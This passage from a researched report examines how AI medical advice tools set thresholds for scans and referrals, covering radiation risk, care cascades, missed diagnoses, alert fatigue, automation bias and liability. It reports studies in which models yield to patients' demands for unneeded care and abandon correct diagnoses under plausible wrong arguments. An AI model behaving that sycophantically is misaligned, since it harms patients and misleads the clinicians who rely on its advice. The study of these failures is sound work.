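| Adults, all scans | 89.9 million | 93,000 | about 970 |
| Children, all scans | 3.1 million | 9,700 | about 320 |

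These averages combine ages with very different risks. The projection is 20 cancers per 1,000 scans for girls under one year old and about 2 per 1,000 for girls aged 15 to 17.

The researchers calculated the dose to each organ from about 121,000 actual scans, then applied risk models based mainly on survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan. Raising or lowering the assumed doses by 20% gave totals between 80,000 and 127,000 cancers. The total covers all scans, including those that saved lives. Earlier research on CT found that 10% to 39% of scans were inappropriate. If the same is true here, and those scans carried average risk, they would account for roughly 10,000 to 40,000 of the cancers.

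The American College of Radiology objected that the risk is theoretical. AuntMinnie's *ACR responds to CT cancer risk study* quotes its statement that no published studies directly link CT scans to cancer. The College is right that nobody counted these 103,000 cancers, but its statement seems too strong for children, because several large studies have found an association in that group. *Radiation safety and cancer risks in pediatric computed tomography*, a 2026 review, reports about 24% more cancers among exposed children in large cohorts, and an absolute risk of about one extra case per 500 to 2,000 scans in selected scenarios. *Factors Associated With CT Scan Repetition in Pediatrics* pooled five studies and found a 49% increase, although one study accounted for 95% of the weight.

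Children who need scans may already have a higher risk of cancer, so an association does not establish that the radiation was responsible. *Balancing patients' benefits and risks in computed tomography*, a viewpoint from the European Society of Radiology, acknowledges this problem but still presents the cohort results as support for the projections. Its figure is one or two blood cancers for every 10,000 children scanned, which is lower than the other estimates partly because it excludes other cancers and covers only the first 12 years.

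Direct evidence on cancer risk from CT scans in adults is limited. Yaw, Song and Ho (2026), in *Dose-related association between radiation exposure from computed tomography (CT) scans*, followed 2,662 trauma patients in Western Australia for a median of 5.9 years. The rate of new cancers rose by 8% for each additional 1,000 units of radiation (95% CI 1% to 16%). A typical whole-body scan delivers about 3,000 units. Only 91 patients developed cancer, and the researchers had to exclude most of the original group from the main analysis because their records did not include smoking status. The patients in the study had serious injuries, and many needed their scans.

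Radiation risk alone seldom determines whether a scan is worthwhile. In the earlier general-practice example, finding one extra case took 228 extra scans. If the extra scans were all CT scans of average adults, they would cause about one future cancer for every four extra cases found.

### Incidental findings, follow-up and bills

An MRI would spare the 40-year-old woman with back pain the radiation, but its findings could still harm her. *Systematic Literature Review of Imaging Features of Spinal Degeneration in Asymptomatic Populations* (Waleed Brinjikji and colleagues, 2015) estimated that half of 40-year-olds without back pain have a bulging disc and 68% have some disc degeneration. Her scan would probably show something abnormal, whether or not it was causing her pain.

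*Observational Study of the Downstream Consequences of Inappropriate MRI of the Lumbar Spine* (Jacobs et al., 2020) compared about 10,000 US veterans who had an MRI within six weeks of seeing a doctor for uncomplicated back pain with about 396,000 who did not. Of those with an early MRI, 1.48% had back surgery, compared with 0.12% of the others. The early-MRI group also received opioids more often (35.1% against 28.6%) and had higher acute care costs ($8,082 against $5,560). Their final pain scores were no better, at 3.99 against 3.87 out of 10. Some of them were probably in worse condition to begin with, so the MRI is unlikely to explain the whole difference in surgery.

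Incidental findings are common too. *Prevalence and outcomes of incidental imaging findings* (Jack O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2018) reports a rate of 22% for MRI of the spine or brain and 45% for CT of the chest. Each finding can lead to another scan, a biopsy or a referral, a sequence doctors call a cascade.

The clearest measurement of a cascade comes from Ishani Ganguli and colleagues (2019), who studied Medicare patients who had an ECG, a cheap test, before cataract surgery. Guidelines advise against it for most of these patients. Those who had the ECG later had 5 to 11 more tests, treatments, visits or other events per 100 people than similar patients who didn't. Across Medicare, the ECGs cost about $3.3 million a year and the care that followed cost up to $35 million. Needless ECGs were also among the chatbots' most frequent errors in the Israeli study that Blizovsky describes. The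 $314 in the *NEJM AI* study covers only the first round of orders, so it leaves out cascades.

Ganguli also led *Cascades of Care After Incidental Findings* (2019), a survey of 376 US physicians. In it, 68.4% reported having seen a cascade cause a patient psychological harm, 57.5% financial burden, and 15.6% physical harm. These are shares of physicians, so they don't measure how many patients were harmed. The survey also found that 90.9% had seen a cascade uncover something important and treatable, which helps explain why doctors find it hard to stop one.

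### When a referral does not happen

For the hypothetical 62-year-old man with iron-deficiency anaemia, the model recommended iron and a follow-up visit in three months. If he has bowel cancer, it can grow during those months because he was not referred. *Mortality due to cancer treatment delay* (Hanna et al., 2020) combined 34 studies and found that each four-week delay in surgery for colon cancer was associated with a 6% higher risk of death. At that rate, a three-month delay would raise the risk by about 19%. If 35 of 100 men like him would otherwise have died of the disease, about 40 would die with the delay. The studies measured delay between diagnosis and treatment, so applying the figure to a delayed diagnosis is an approximation.

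The advice may also lead him to wait longer than it recommended. He has been told that his tiredness has an explanation and a treatment, so he may put up with new symptoms. In a 2015 paper in *BMJ Open*, Cristina Renzi and colleagues reviewed research on this kind of false reassurance. After an all-clear, some people assumed later symptoms were harmless, and others hesitated to go back because they feared seeming like hypochondriacs.

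Some conditions, such as cauda equina syndrome, cause damage within hours or days. A spinal abscess, an infection next to the spinal cord, can cause paralysis. David Newman-Toker and colleagues (2023), in *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA*, estimated that doctors initially miss 62% of spinal abscesses, compared with 1.5% of heart attacks.

The most widely cited estimate of the total harm comes from the same study, which attributes 371,000 deaths and 424,000 permanent disabilities a year in the United States to misdiagnosis, a total of 795,000 serious harms (plausible range 598,000 to 1,023,000). For each of 15 diseases, the researchers multiplied the number of new cases by the share that doctors misdiagnose and by the share of misdiagnosed patients who are seriously harmed. They then extrapolated to all other diseases. An error in any of these rates therefore affects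 the total. Many of the patients were also so ill that a prompt diagnosis might not have saved them.

Reviews of individual records suggest a smaller toll in hospitals. In *Diagnostic Errors in Hospitalized Adults Who Died or Were Transferred to Intensive Care*, Andrew Auerbach and colleagues (2024) had physicians examine 2,428 records from 29 US hospitals. The physicians found a diagnostic error in 23% of the cases and judged that errors had contributed to 6.6% of the deaths. If that share applied to the roughly 700,000 people who die in US hospitals each year, errors would contribute to about 46,000 deaths. The two estimates measure different things, because someone reading a hospital record may not see that a family doctor missed the disease a year earlier, and the hospital figure leaves out everyone who died at home.

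Newman-Toker also led an earlier report on emergency departments, published in 2022 by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. It implied that misdiagnosis in emergency care causes about 250,000 deaths a year. Emergency physicians' organisations rejected the figure, and critics pointed out that the death rate behind it came from one death among 503 patients in a Canadian study.

These figures are all for human clinicians. No comparable estimate exists for language models, although omissions made up most of their severe errors in the NOHARM tests. The figures also don't show how many deaths a lower threshold for scans and referrals would prevent, because many misdiagnosed patients had plenty of tests, but somebody misread them or didn't act on the results.

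### Who notices the harm, and who pays for it

A missed emergency often comes to light within days, when the patient arrives at a hospital much sicker. The harm from a needless scan is harder to recognise. In the projections by Smith-Bindman and colleagues, the risk of most solid cancers phases in between about 4 and 11 years after the scan, and nobody can tell such a cancer from one that would have occurred anyway. A patient who has a harmless nodule removed may be grateful to the doctor who ordered the scan. Missed diagnoses can also stay hidden, especially when the only record of the advice is on the patient's phone.

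The worst consequences of a miss usually fall on one person and their family. Over-recommendation takes up the patient's time and may leave them with a bill, and it also burdens people who pay taxes or insurance premiums and anyone waiting for the same scanner. Owens and Bettelheim (2026), in *Medical AI's cost-benefit dilemma*, quote Bob Wachter, chair of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, who argues that machines set to optimise care for every individual would put society "on a path toward bankruptcy". He also expects that making cost-effectiveness the default would quickly bring accusations of "AI death panels".

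Both kinds of harm affect some patient groups more than others. *Mount Sinai flags AI bias in clinical decision-making*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the models in the Mount Sinai study recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often as warranted for some groups. Owens and Bettelheim describe an older hospital algorithm, built to optimise spending, that could pass over Black patients who were sicker and needed more care.

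Unnecessary care can have irreversible consequences, such as surgery on a harmless disc or a dose of radiation. A missed illness is often recoverable if the patient knows which symptoms should bring him back and can get an appointment when they appear. There are therefore many exceptions to the argument people often make for a low threshold, that a needless visit is reversible and a missed illness is not. The argument does hold when comparing a wasted afternoon in an emergency department with a fatal heart attack.

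A missed diagnosis is also much easier to sue over than an unnecessary blood panel, because the patient has been injured and there is a record of what the doctor failed to do. Ali Saber Tehrani and colleagues (2013) analysed 25 years of US malpractice payments and found that diagnostic errors accounted for 28.6% of paid claims and 35.2% of the money paid out.

Some lawsuits over software allege that it led to patients getting too little care. Patients and families are suing the US insurer UnitedHealth, alleging that it used a predictive tool called nH Predict instead of physicians to decide when rehabilitation or nursing care should end. UnitedHealth denies using the tool in coverage decisions. A similar case accuses another insurer, Humana, of imposing a standard recovery time on patients who needed longer. These are predictive tools, not chatbots, but the suits suggest how a system that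 recommends too little care could lead to litigation.

Even a missed diagnosis may be hard to trace to a language model. Owens and Bettelheim report that legal experts think malpractice and product liability law fit AI poorly, because a model's performance varies between hospitals and how it works can be hard to understand. Some experts want hospitals to be responsible for vetting the models they provide, but hospitals often lack the information to vet them well.

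These differences probably affect the thresholds organisations choose. A hospital or developer will hear about a missed stroke from the family, the press or a lawyer, but it will learn about a thousand needless scans only if it counts them.

### The same error across many patients

A doctor who orders too many scans affects her own patients, and a colleague who orders too few partly offsets her in the hospital's totals. If both follow the same AI model, they may err in the same direction. In a March 2026 survey by Doximity, which sells AI tools to doctors, 74% of physicians used AI daily and 40% several times a day, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. Much of that use is for paperwork.

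*SycoEval-EM* tested how 19 models responded to patients' demands for unneeded care. Seven gave in to fewer than 10% of the demands, while six gave in to more than 52%. Model size, release date and scores on medical benchmarks did not reliably predict which group a model would be in. A hospital that chose between two of these models by their exam results could therefore unknowingly change how it responds to thousands of insistent patients.

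Shared errors also make second opinions less useful. Suppose each of two doctors has a 10% chance of missing a diabetic emergency in a patient who looks well. If their errors are independent, the chance that both miss it is 1%. If both follow the same model, and it always misses the same 10% of these patients, the chance is 10%. The true figure would be somewhere in between, because doctors can overrule the model and because models sometimes give a different answer when asked again, as the German emergency study found.

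The same uniformity makes errors easier to correct. Changing the habits of a thousand doctors takes years of training and reminders, but a developer can change a model's threshold for all its users in one update. The developers of the algorithm that passed over Black patients worked with outside researchers to reduce its bias. An update can also introduce a new error for every user at once, so a hospital can learn little about this year's version from an audit of last year's.

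### Places with long waits or few scanners

An extra scan does little harm to other patients when the scanner would otherwise have stood idle. When the scanner is nearly full, it can do a great deal. Suppose each scan takes 30 minutes and requests arrive at random. In the simplest queueing model, the average wait is

30 minutes × u / (1 − u)

where u is the share of its working time that the scanner is busy. At 80% busy, the wait is 2 hours. A model that adds 5% more requests raises it to about 2.6 hours. At 95% busy, the wait starts at 9.5 hours, and the same 5% raises it to about 200 hours, or 25 eight-hour working days. A real hospital would open the scanner in the evenings or turn some requests away before that happened, but either response has its own cost.

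In *Association between delays to patient admission from the emergency department and all-cause 30-day mortality*, Simon Jones and colleagues (2022) analysed more than five million admissions in England and estimated one extra death for every 82 patients whose move to a ward was delayed beyond six to eight hours after arrival. These delays arise mainly because wards are full, so a needless admission adds to them by taking a bed. A needless trip to the emergency department that ends with the patient going home probably adds little.

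The supply of MRI scanners differs between countries. Godwin Ogbole and colleagues (2018), in *Survey of magnetic resonance imaging availability in West Africa*, counted 84 scanners for more than 370 million people, or fewer than 0.25 per million. The United States has roughly 40 per million. For the woman with back pain, a needless MRI in Boston means a bill and perhaps a cascade of follow-up care. In much of West Africa, it could mean a day's travel and a large share of her family's income, and it would take a slot from someone who might have a tumour.

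A shortage of scanners raises the threshold for recommending a scan, but the threshold is lower for a patient who has travelled all day to a clinic and may be unable to come back next week if she gets worse. Which effect is larger will depend on the disease and the place, so a restrained model isn't always better where scanners are scarce.

One of the few studies to go beyond written advice, *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), took place in such a setting, at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria. Health workers drafted a care plan for each patient, received feedback from a language model and could then revise the plan. Physicians at the clinics examined and treated the same patients, and compared the plans without knowing which had received feedback. Laboratory tests checked for common conditions.

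The health workers changed their prescribing for more than half of the patients and were pleased with the model's advice. Academic physicians who later read a sample of the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had seen the patients found little or no improvement. The model's feedback led to fewer negative malaria tests but more negative tests for urinary infections and HIV, with no significant increase in cases found. Most studies of models' advice also judge plans on paper, which in these clinics gave a more favourable result than examining the patients did.

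## How each profile affects clinicians' trust and decisions

A model's recommendation affects a patient only if somebody acts on it. If a model recommends an MRI for the woman with new back pain, her doctor can ignore it, and that decision will depend partly on how the model's advice turned out for earlier patients. If most of its warnings were needless, the doctor may dismiss this one without reading it, a habit called alert fatigue. If its advice has nearly always been sound, the doctor may stop checking it and accept its mistakes too, which is called automation bias.

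### How needless alerts teach clinicians to ignore a system

An alert is useful here if the patient has the disease. The share of alerts that are useful is the positive predictive value:

(sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

The table applies this to the two hypothetical systems from earlier. System A escalates readily, with a sensitivity of 0.98 and a false-positive rate of 0.40. System B escalates less readily, with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a false-positive rate of 0.10.

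| Prevalence | Useful alerts, A | Useful alerts, B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 38% | 68% |
| 5% | 11% | 31% |
| 1% | 2.4% | 7.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

At 1% prevalence, roughly the rate in the general practice, A produces about 41 alerts for every patient who has the disease. A doctor who dismissed them all would be right 40 times out of 41, so her experience would seem to confirm that the alerts are worthless.

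Alert fatigue can cancel the advantage of a more sensitive system. If doctors acted on half of A's alerts and nine-tenths of B's, and dismissed the rest regardless of who was ill, they would find 49% of cases with A and about 76% with B. A test of the software alone would still show that A misses fewer patients.

Those response rates are invented, but clinicians ignored older kinds of alert at least as often. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those overrides were probably correct, so the rate alone doesn't measure fatigue. Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) came closer to measuring it when they found that US primary care clinicians' likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder in the same visit.

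A chatbot that answers a doctor's question doesn't interrupt her in this way. She may still learn to skim its list of suggested tests, although that is conjecture.

### How sound advice teaches clinicians to stop checking

System B creates the opposite problem. In the general practice, it recommends no scan for about 892 of every 1,000 patients and is wrong about only one or two of them. A doctor who rechecked each of those patients would find no mistakes for months at a time. She would probably stop eventually, and the patients B misses would then have no other protection.

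Qazi and colleagues (2026), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested how physicians respond to wrong advice from an AI. The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each worked through six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Half the physicians received sound advice on every case. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put clinically significant errors into the advice on three cases.

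About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician. Blinded physicians scored everyone's diagnostic reasoning, including the next steps they proposed. The average score was 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (95% CI 7.3 to 20.7). If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, it averaged about 28 points per altered case.

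The trial had no group without AI advice, so it shows that flawed advice is worse than sound advice but not how flawed advice compares with no advice. Some of the gap between the groups may exist because sound advice helped one group, not because flawed advice harmed the other. The flawed advice also had errors in half the cases, far more than a doctor would expect from a product she uses every day, and she might be even less watchful if errors were rare.

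Doctors can also make too little use of good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave half of 50 US physicians access to GPT-4. That half scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, almost the same as the 74% scored by physicians with only conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points above the conventional group, so the physicians with access evidently left much of its help unused.

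### Citations that make wrong answers convincing

Both failures appear in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (August 2026), a study of dermatology questions. Chanda, Wies and colleagues built a system called CORA that retrieves passages from guidelines and textbooks and cites them with its answer. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions unaided. After each question, they saw CORA's answer, judged whether each cited passage supported it, and could change their own answer.

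Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The table covers the decisions in which either the physician or CORA was right at first, but not both.

| First answers | What the physician did | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right | Adopted the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
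| Physician right, CORA wrong | Kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Trusting a supportive citation was generally sensible. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters found such a citation and on 65.8% of the others. But when a wrong answer seemed to have support, physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases.

The same thing could happen with imaging. A model might recommend an MRI for the woman with three days of back pain and cite a real guideline passage that calls MRI "usually appropriate". If the passage is about patients who have already had six weeks of treatment, it is on the right topic but doesn't support the scan, and a busy doctor could easily miss that.

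The last row of the table is based on only 48 decisions. Chanda and colleagues also didn't assign supportive and unsupportive citations at random, so the questions with supportive citations may have differed in other ways. Everyone answered unaided first, so some of the gain in accuracy may have come from thinking about the question twice.

### When the clinician's view steers the model

Doctors often tell a model what they think before they ask for its answer. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this changes the answer, using 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 21 versions of eight models. Some versions differed only in how much they reasoned before answering.

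Each model first gave its own list of possible diagnoses and next steps. It then received the same case with a clinician's reasoning attached and an instruction to do its own analysis. In one condition, the reasoning came from an expert and included the right diagnosis. In the other, the reasoning left out the right diagnosis and included next steps that an inexperienced clinician might plausibly choose.

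Expert reasoning increased how often the models included the right diagnosis by 20.4 percentage points on average. Much of that gain could have come from copying, since the answer was in the text. Misleading reasoning reduced the rate by 5.4 points on average, but by 29.8 points for GPT-4o and hardly at all for Gemini 3 Pro.

The models' plans also changed after they saw an expert's reasoning, including at least three of the expert's next steps in 53.8% of runs, up from 20.3%. But the models picked up harmful steps too, from misleading suggestions that clinicians had graded by the worst harm each could do. The average model repeated 41.0% of the suggestions that could cause severe harm, and 32.1% of those that could cause death, in at least one of a case's 20 runs. The shares it repeated in more than half of the runs were much lower, at 9.7% and 5.3% respectively.

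In another experiment, a simulated clinician argued with models about their diagnoses, and the models that were easier to correct were often also easier to mislead. GPT-4o changed a wrong diagnosis every time it was given a correct argument, but in 97.0% of the runs in which it was right, it abandoned its diagnosis when given a plausible incorrect argument. The versions of GPT-5 that reasoned before answering accepted correction in only about 27% of runs and abandoned a correct diagnosis in about 6%.

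Steering also makes a model's second opinion less independent. If a doctor who habitually orders early scans mentions that she is considering an MRI, the model may return a plan that includes one, and she could reasonably take this as independent support. Lopez and colleagues did not test whether models copy a doctor's general readiness to order tests, but the shift in next steps makes it likely.

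One recommendation for using easily swayed models is to ask for the model's opinion before sharing one's own. This keeps the doctor's view from influencing the model, but the model's answer can still influence the doctor. *Explainability matters* (Wei, Verona and colleagues, 2025) cites radiology research in which people reading images stayed most independent when the software gave its opinion second. A doctor can protect against both problems by writing down her plan, asking the model without revealing it, and then comparing the two. If she has already shared her view, telling the model that she isn't confident in it also helps. In tests on three models, doing so recovered most or all of the accuracy lost to misleading reasoning.

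### AI Consult in Nairobi's clinics

The experiments so far used written cases, but Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, put a language model into daily use and had to deal with alert fatigue. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship, see most of its patients. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes Penda's tool, AI Consult, which runs GPT-4o in the background of each visit and reviews the notes, tests, diagnosis and treatment as the clinician enters them.

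AI Consult grades its concern by colour:

- green, a tick, for no concern
- yellow, a bell that the clinician may open or ignore, for moderate concern
- red, a pop-up that she must acknowledge before continuing, for a safety-critical problem.

The clinician makes every decision, including whether to change anything after a red alert. Penda set the boundaries between colours by giving the model written definitions and examples. In early testing, the model gave red alerts too often for gaps in the patient's history. The gaps were real, but fixing all of them would have changed the clinicians' work too much, so Penda relaxed the threshold for history gaps. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, could still trigger a red alert.

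From January to April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics, and the researchers compared 39,849 visits. The software ran silently for the other clinicians, so the researchers could count the alerts those clinicians would have seen. At first the visible alerts made little difference, and 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with at least one red alert unresolved. Penda then made the software faster and more reliable, had respected colleagues coach the others, and showed clinicians how their record compared with their peers'. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians who had AI Consult and stayed at about 40% among the rest.

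Clinicians with the tool also began to avoid some problems before any alert appeared. The share of their visits that triggered an initial red alert fell from 45% to 35%. Well-chosen alerts can therefore reduce the need for later ones.

Independent physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, rated a sample of 5,666 visits. The table gives the results after the first month.

| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI Consult | Visits per error avoided |
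|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 31.8% | 11 |
| Tests | 10.3% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 18 |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 14 |

The result for tests is the weakest, losing statistical significance once the researchers accounted for differences between clinicians. The raters counted both missing and inappropriate tests as errors. They found fewer visits in which a key test was missing, but this doesn't show whether clinicians ordered more tests in total.

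The colours were also least informative about tests. For diagnosis, the raters found errors in 46.2% of visits that ended in red, 35.3% of those that ended in yellow and 20.5% of those that ended in green. For tests, the figures were 29.4%, 32.5% and 30.7%. So a red alert about tests still showing at the end of a visit gave almost no indication of whether the clinician had made a mistake, although few visits ended that way.

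The raters judged only what was in the record, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement, especially in history-taking, may be better documentation. OpenAI paid for the study, and several of its employees took part.

The median visit was also longer, at 16.4 minutes against 13.0. At follow-up calls eight days later, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. This difference could be due to chance, and about 60% of patients didn't answer. Korom and colleagues found no case in which the tool's advice caused harm. One infant in the AI group died after AI Consult had issued red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. The death happened in the first month, when the pop-ups were unreliable, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw the alerts.

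### The randomised trial that followed

A more rigorous test of patient outcomes began four days after the first study ended. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a trial that randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or a delayed referral.

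Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77), but the confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08. The estimate is compatible with a range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

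Experts preferred the records of clinicians who had the tool, as the academic physicians did in the Nigerian study. There was no sign of a surge in testing in the few areas the trial measured. Among patients classified as at risk of diabetes, 5.1% had a test in the AI group and 5.8% in the control group. Spending on antibiotics fell by about $0.15 per patient, more than the $0.04 the model cost to run.

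In the same trial, an expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts, the most serious kind, and rated 91.8% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed 19.5% of the 1,000 alerts, partly followed 57.3% and ignored 23.2%. The panel considered 716 of their responses unjustified. Because clinicians had fully followed only 195 alerts, at least 521 of the unjustified responses were to alerts they had ignored or only partly followed.

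That looks like too little trust in mostly good advice. Clinicians in the trial got no encouragement to use the tool, whereas Penda had coached clinicians during the earlier study. But a panel that reads the notes afterwards has more time than a clinician with a full waiting room, and it may not know which drugs were in stock. Clinicians in the earlier study complained that AI Consult recommended treatments they couldn't provide and exaggerated simple conditions.

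A single alert can still matter a great deal. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes how Njeri, a clinical officer, listened to an infant's heart, heard a murmur and referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. She credits AI Consult and says she would otherwise have missed it. A trial of this size is unlikely to detect such a rare benefit.

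### Liability for following or overriding advice

Clinicians also have to consider what happens to them if they are wrong. If the woman's doctor overrides a recommended MRI and the woman turns out to have a spinal infection, the software's log may show the warning and when the doctor dismissed it. If the doctor orders a needless MRI, the doctor just looks thorough in the record, and the woman is unlikely to sue.

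In a 2025 experiment led by Michael Bernstein of Brown University, 1,334 US adults acted as mock jurors in an invented malpractice case against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. When an AI system had also missed the bleed, half of the participants sided with the patient, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). When the AI had caught it, 72.9% judged against the radiologist, according to AZmed, a company that sells AI for radiology.

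Participants judged the doctor less harshly when they were told about the AI's mistakes. When both the doctor and the AI had missed the bleed, the share siding with the patient fell from half to one-third once participants learned how often the AI wrongly clears a scan. Jurors might also be more lenient toward a doctor who overrode system A if they knew that about 40 of its 41 alerts in a practice like hers are needless.

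A doctor's workflow can also affect whether people blame them for a mistake. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a radiologist who rejected a correct AI warning of a brain bleed, after which the patient received a blood thinner and suffered brain damage. Nearly 75% found that he had failed in his duty of care if he had read the scan once, with the AI's result in front of him, compared with 53% if he had read it both before and after seeing the result. Forming an opinion first therefore seems to offer some legal protection as well as a defence against automation bias.

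An earlier experiment, by Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer (2021), varied whether the AI recommended standard or unusual treatment and whether the physician accepted the recommendation. The patient was harmed in every scenario. Jurors were more lenient towards physicians who had accepted a standard recommendation, but HealthExec reports that they were not more lenient towards those who rejected unusual advice and gave standard care. This is discouraging for a doctor who follows guidelines by declining a scan the AI recommends. None of these experiments involved a patient harmed by a needless scan, so they measure only one side of the asymmetry.

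### A model of defensive agreement

Wei and colleagues use a simple model to show why doctors might follow an AI to protect themselves. Let p be the probability that the AI is right. A doctor who disagrees with it when it is right bears the full liability, L. A doctor who agrees with it when it is wrong bears only a share, s, of that liability, because she can point to the AI's advice and perhaps blame its manufacturer. Her expected cost is (1 − p) × s × L if she agrees and p × L if she disagrees. She protects herself by agreeing whenever

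p > s / (1 + s)

If a clinician would bear all the liability for following bad advice, she should agree with the AI when it is right more than half the time. If she would bear half the liability, the threshold falls to one-third. Wei and colleagues call this kind of agreement a new form of defensive medicine.

The model treats all wrong advice alike, but s should be much smaller for a needless scan than for a missed illness. If s is 0.01 for a needless scan, the doctor protects herself by ordering a recommended scan whenever the chance that the patient needs it is above about 1%. System A's alerts are right 2.4% of the time in the general practice, so she should order the scan even though she has learned that nearly all of the alerts are needless. Fear of a claim therefore gives her a reason to follow alerts that fatigue would lead her to ignore.

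System B's advice to wait is right more than 99% of the time, so habit and self-protection both favour accepting it. Neither gives the doctor a reason to look harder for the patient B has missed.

Wei and colleagues argue that explanations would help. If an AI fully explains its reasoning, they expect the doctor to bear all the liability for following a mistake she could have noticed. Checking the AI's advice would then protect her better than agreeing automatically, provided she is at least half as diligent as a perfect practitioner. If the AI is right 70% of the time and its explanations are only half as good, she must be about 81% as diligent. They assume that clearer explanations make errors easier to find, but in Chanda and colleagues' study, convincing citations seemed to do the opposite. Their model is purely theoretical, and its liability figures are assumptions.

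### What courts have not settled

Sermo's *Who is responsible when AI makes a medical mistake?* describes case law on AI in healthcare as thin in 2026. Sermo expects courts to focus on the doctor's own judgement, as they have in cases about electronic records, and to ask whether relying on the software was reasonable. A court could decide that a doctor who followed a widely used model acted reasonably, or that she should have noticed its mistake.

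Studies of mock jurors can't settle this, because participants read a short summary alone, without hearing lawyers or expert witnesses or deliberating with other jurors, and because many real claims never reach a jury. It is also unclear how much weight a court would give to a log of dismissed alerts, whether it would let a doctor cite the system's false-alarm rate in her defence, and whether a hospital that pressed its staff to follow alerts would share the blame when an alert was wrong.

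For now, the usual advice is to write down the reason for a decision. MDLinx's *AI and malpractice risk* suggests that a claim may depend on whether the doctor considered the AI's input, whether she overrode it, and why. The woman's doctor could record that she found no red flags, that the Appropriateness Criteria advise against an early MRI, and that she will examine the patient again on a set date. This would show that she had weighed the AI's recommendation, but it is still uncertain how much the note would protect her if the patient did have an infection.

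## Changing the threshold, and who should choose it

The simplest way to change a model's threshold is to tell it to spend less. The *NEJM AI* study that compared the cost of models' and physicians' care plans tested two such instructions. According to TechTarget, one was to be cost-conscious and the other was to be extremely unwilling to spend money. Both made the models' plans cheaper, but they still cost more than the physicians' plans.

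Prompts like these give more weight to the harm of acting unnecessarily (H in the threshold formula) without specifying how much. A lower bill also doesn't show whether the model dropped needless thyroid tests or the orders that made nearly a fifth of the plans better than the physician's own.

In the San Francisco emergency study, telling GPT-4 to recommend imaging only "if absolutely required" lowered its false-positive rate by 17 percentage points and its sensitivity by 10. About two-thirds of that hospital's emergency patients had imaging, so for every 1,000 patients, the instruction would avoid about 57 unneeded scans and miss about 67 that the doctors had ordered. In a clinic where only 5% of patients need a scan, it would avoid about 160 unneeded scans per 1,000 patients and miss 5 needed ones. Whether the instruction helps or harms could therefore depend on how many patients need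 a scan.

A prompt can also state how bad each error is, but small models often don't follow such statements. Other wording may reduce vague referrals by getting the model to give a definite answer, so that the patient has less need to see a doctor for one. Johnson and Gaissmaier (2026) found that models departed from US preventive-care recommendations mainly by avoiding definite statements, and that some prompting approaches brought them closer to the recommendations.

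### Correcting the answers afterwards

A hospital can also leave the model unchanged and adjust how its own software uses the model's answers. If the model often rates patients "urgent" when they could wait a week, the software can move those patients down a level, as researchers did with the psychiatric chatbots.

To fit such a rule safely, the hospital needs its own cases with agreed answers, and probably too few of them will be emergencies. If a rule misses none of 60 emergencies, the true miss rate could still be nearly 5%. On an advice line where 2% of callers have an emergency, finding 60 emergencies takes about 3,000 calls. The hospital would also have to repeat the check after every model update, because a correction for last year's over-triage could cause under-triage if the updated model no longer over-triages.

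A model that reports a probability gives the hospital more freedom to choose a cutoff that suits its patients, but the hospital would first have to check those probabilities against local outcomes. Neither approach can help a patient the model has ranked wrongly, such as the man with iron-deficiency anaemia whose referral came fifteenth on the list.

### Asking questions before recommending

A model sometimes escalates because it lacks a fact that the patient could easily supply. Suppose 15 of 1,000 patients with new back pain have a serious cause, and the threshold for an MRI is a 1% risk. With no other information, the model should recommend a scan for everyone, because each patient's risk is 1.5%.

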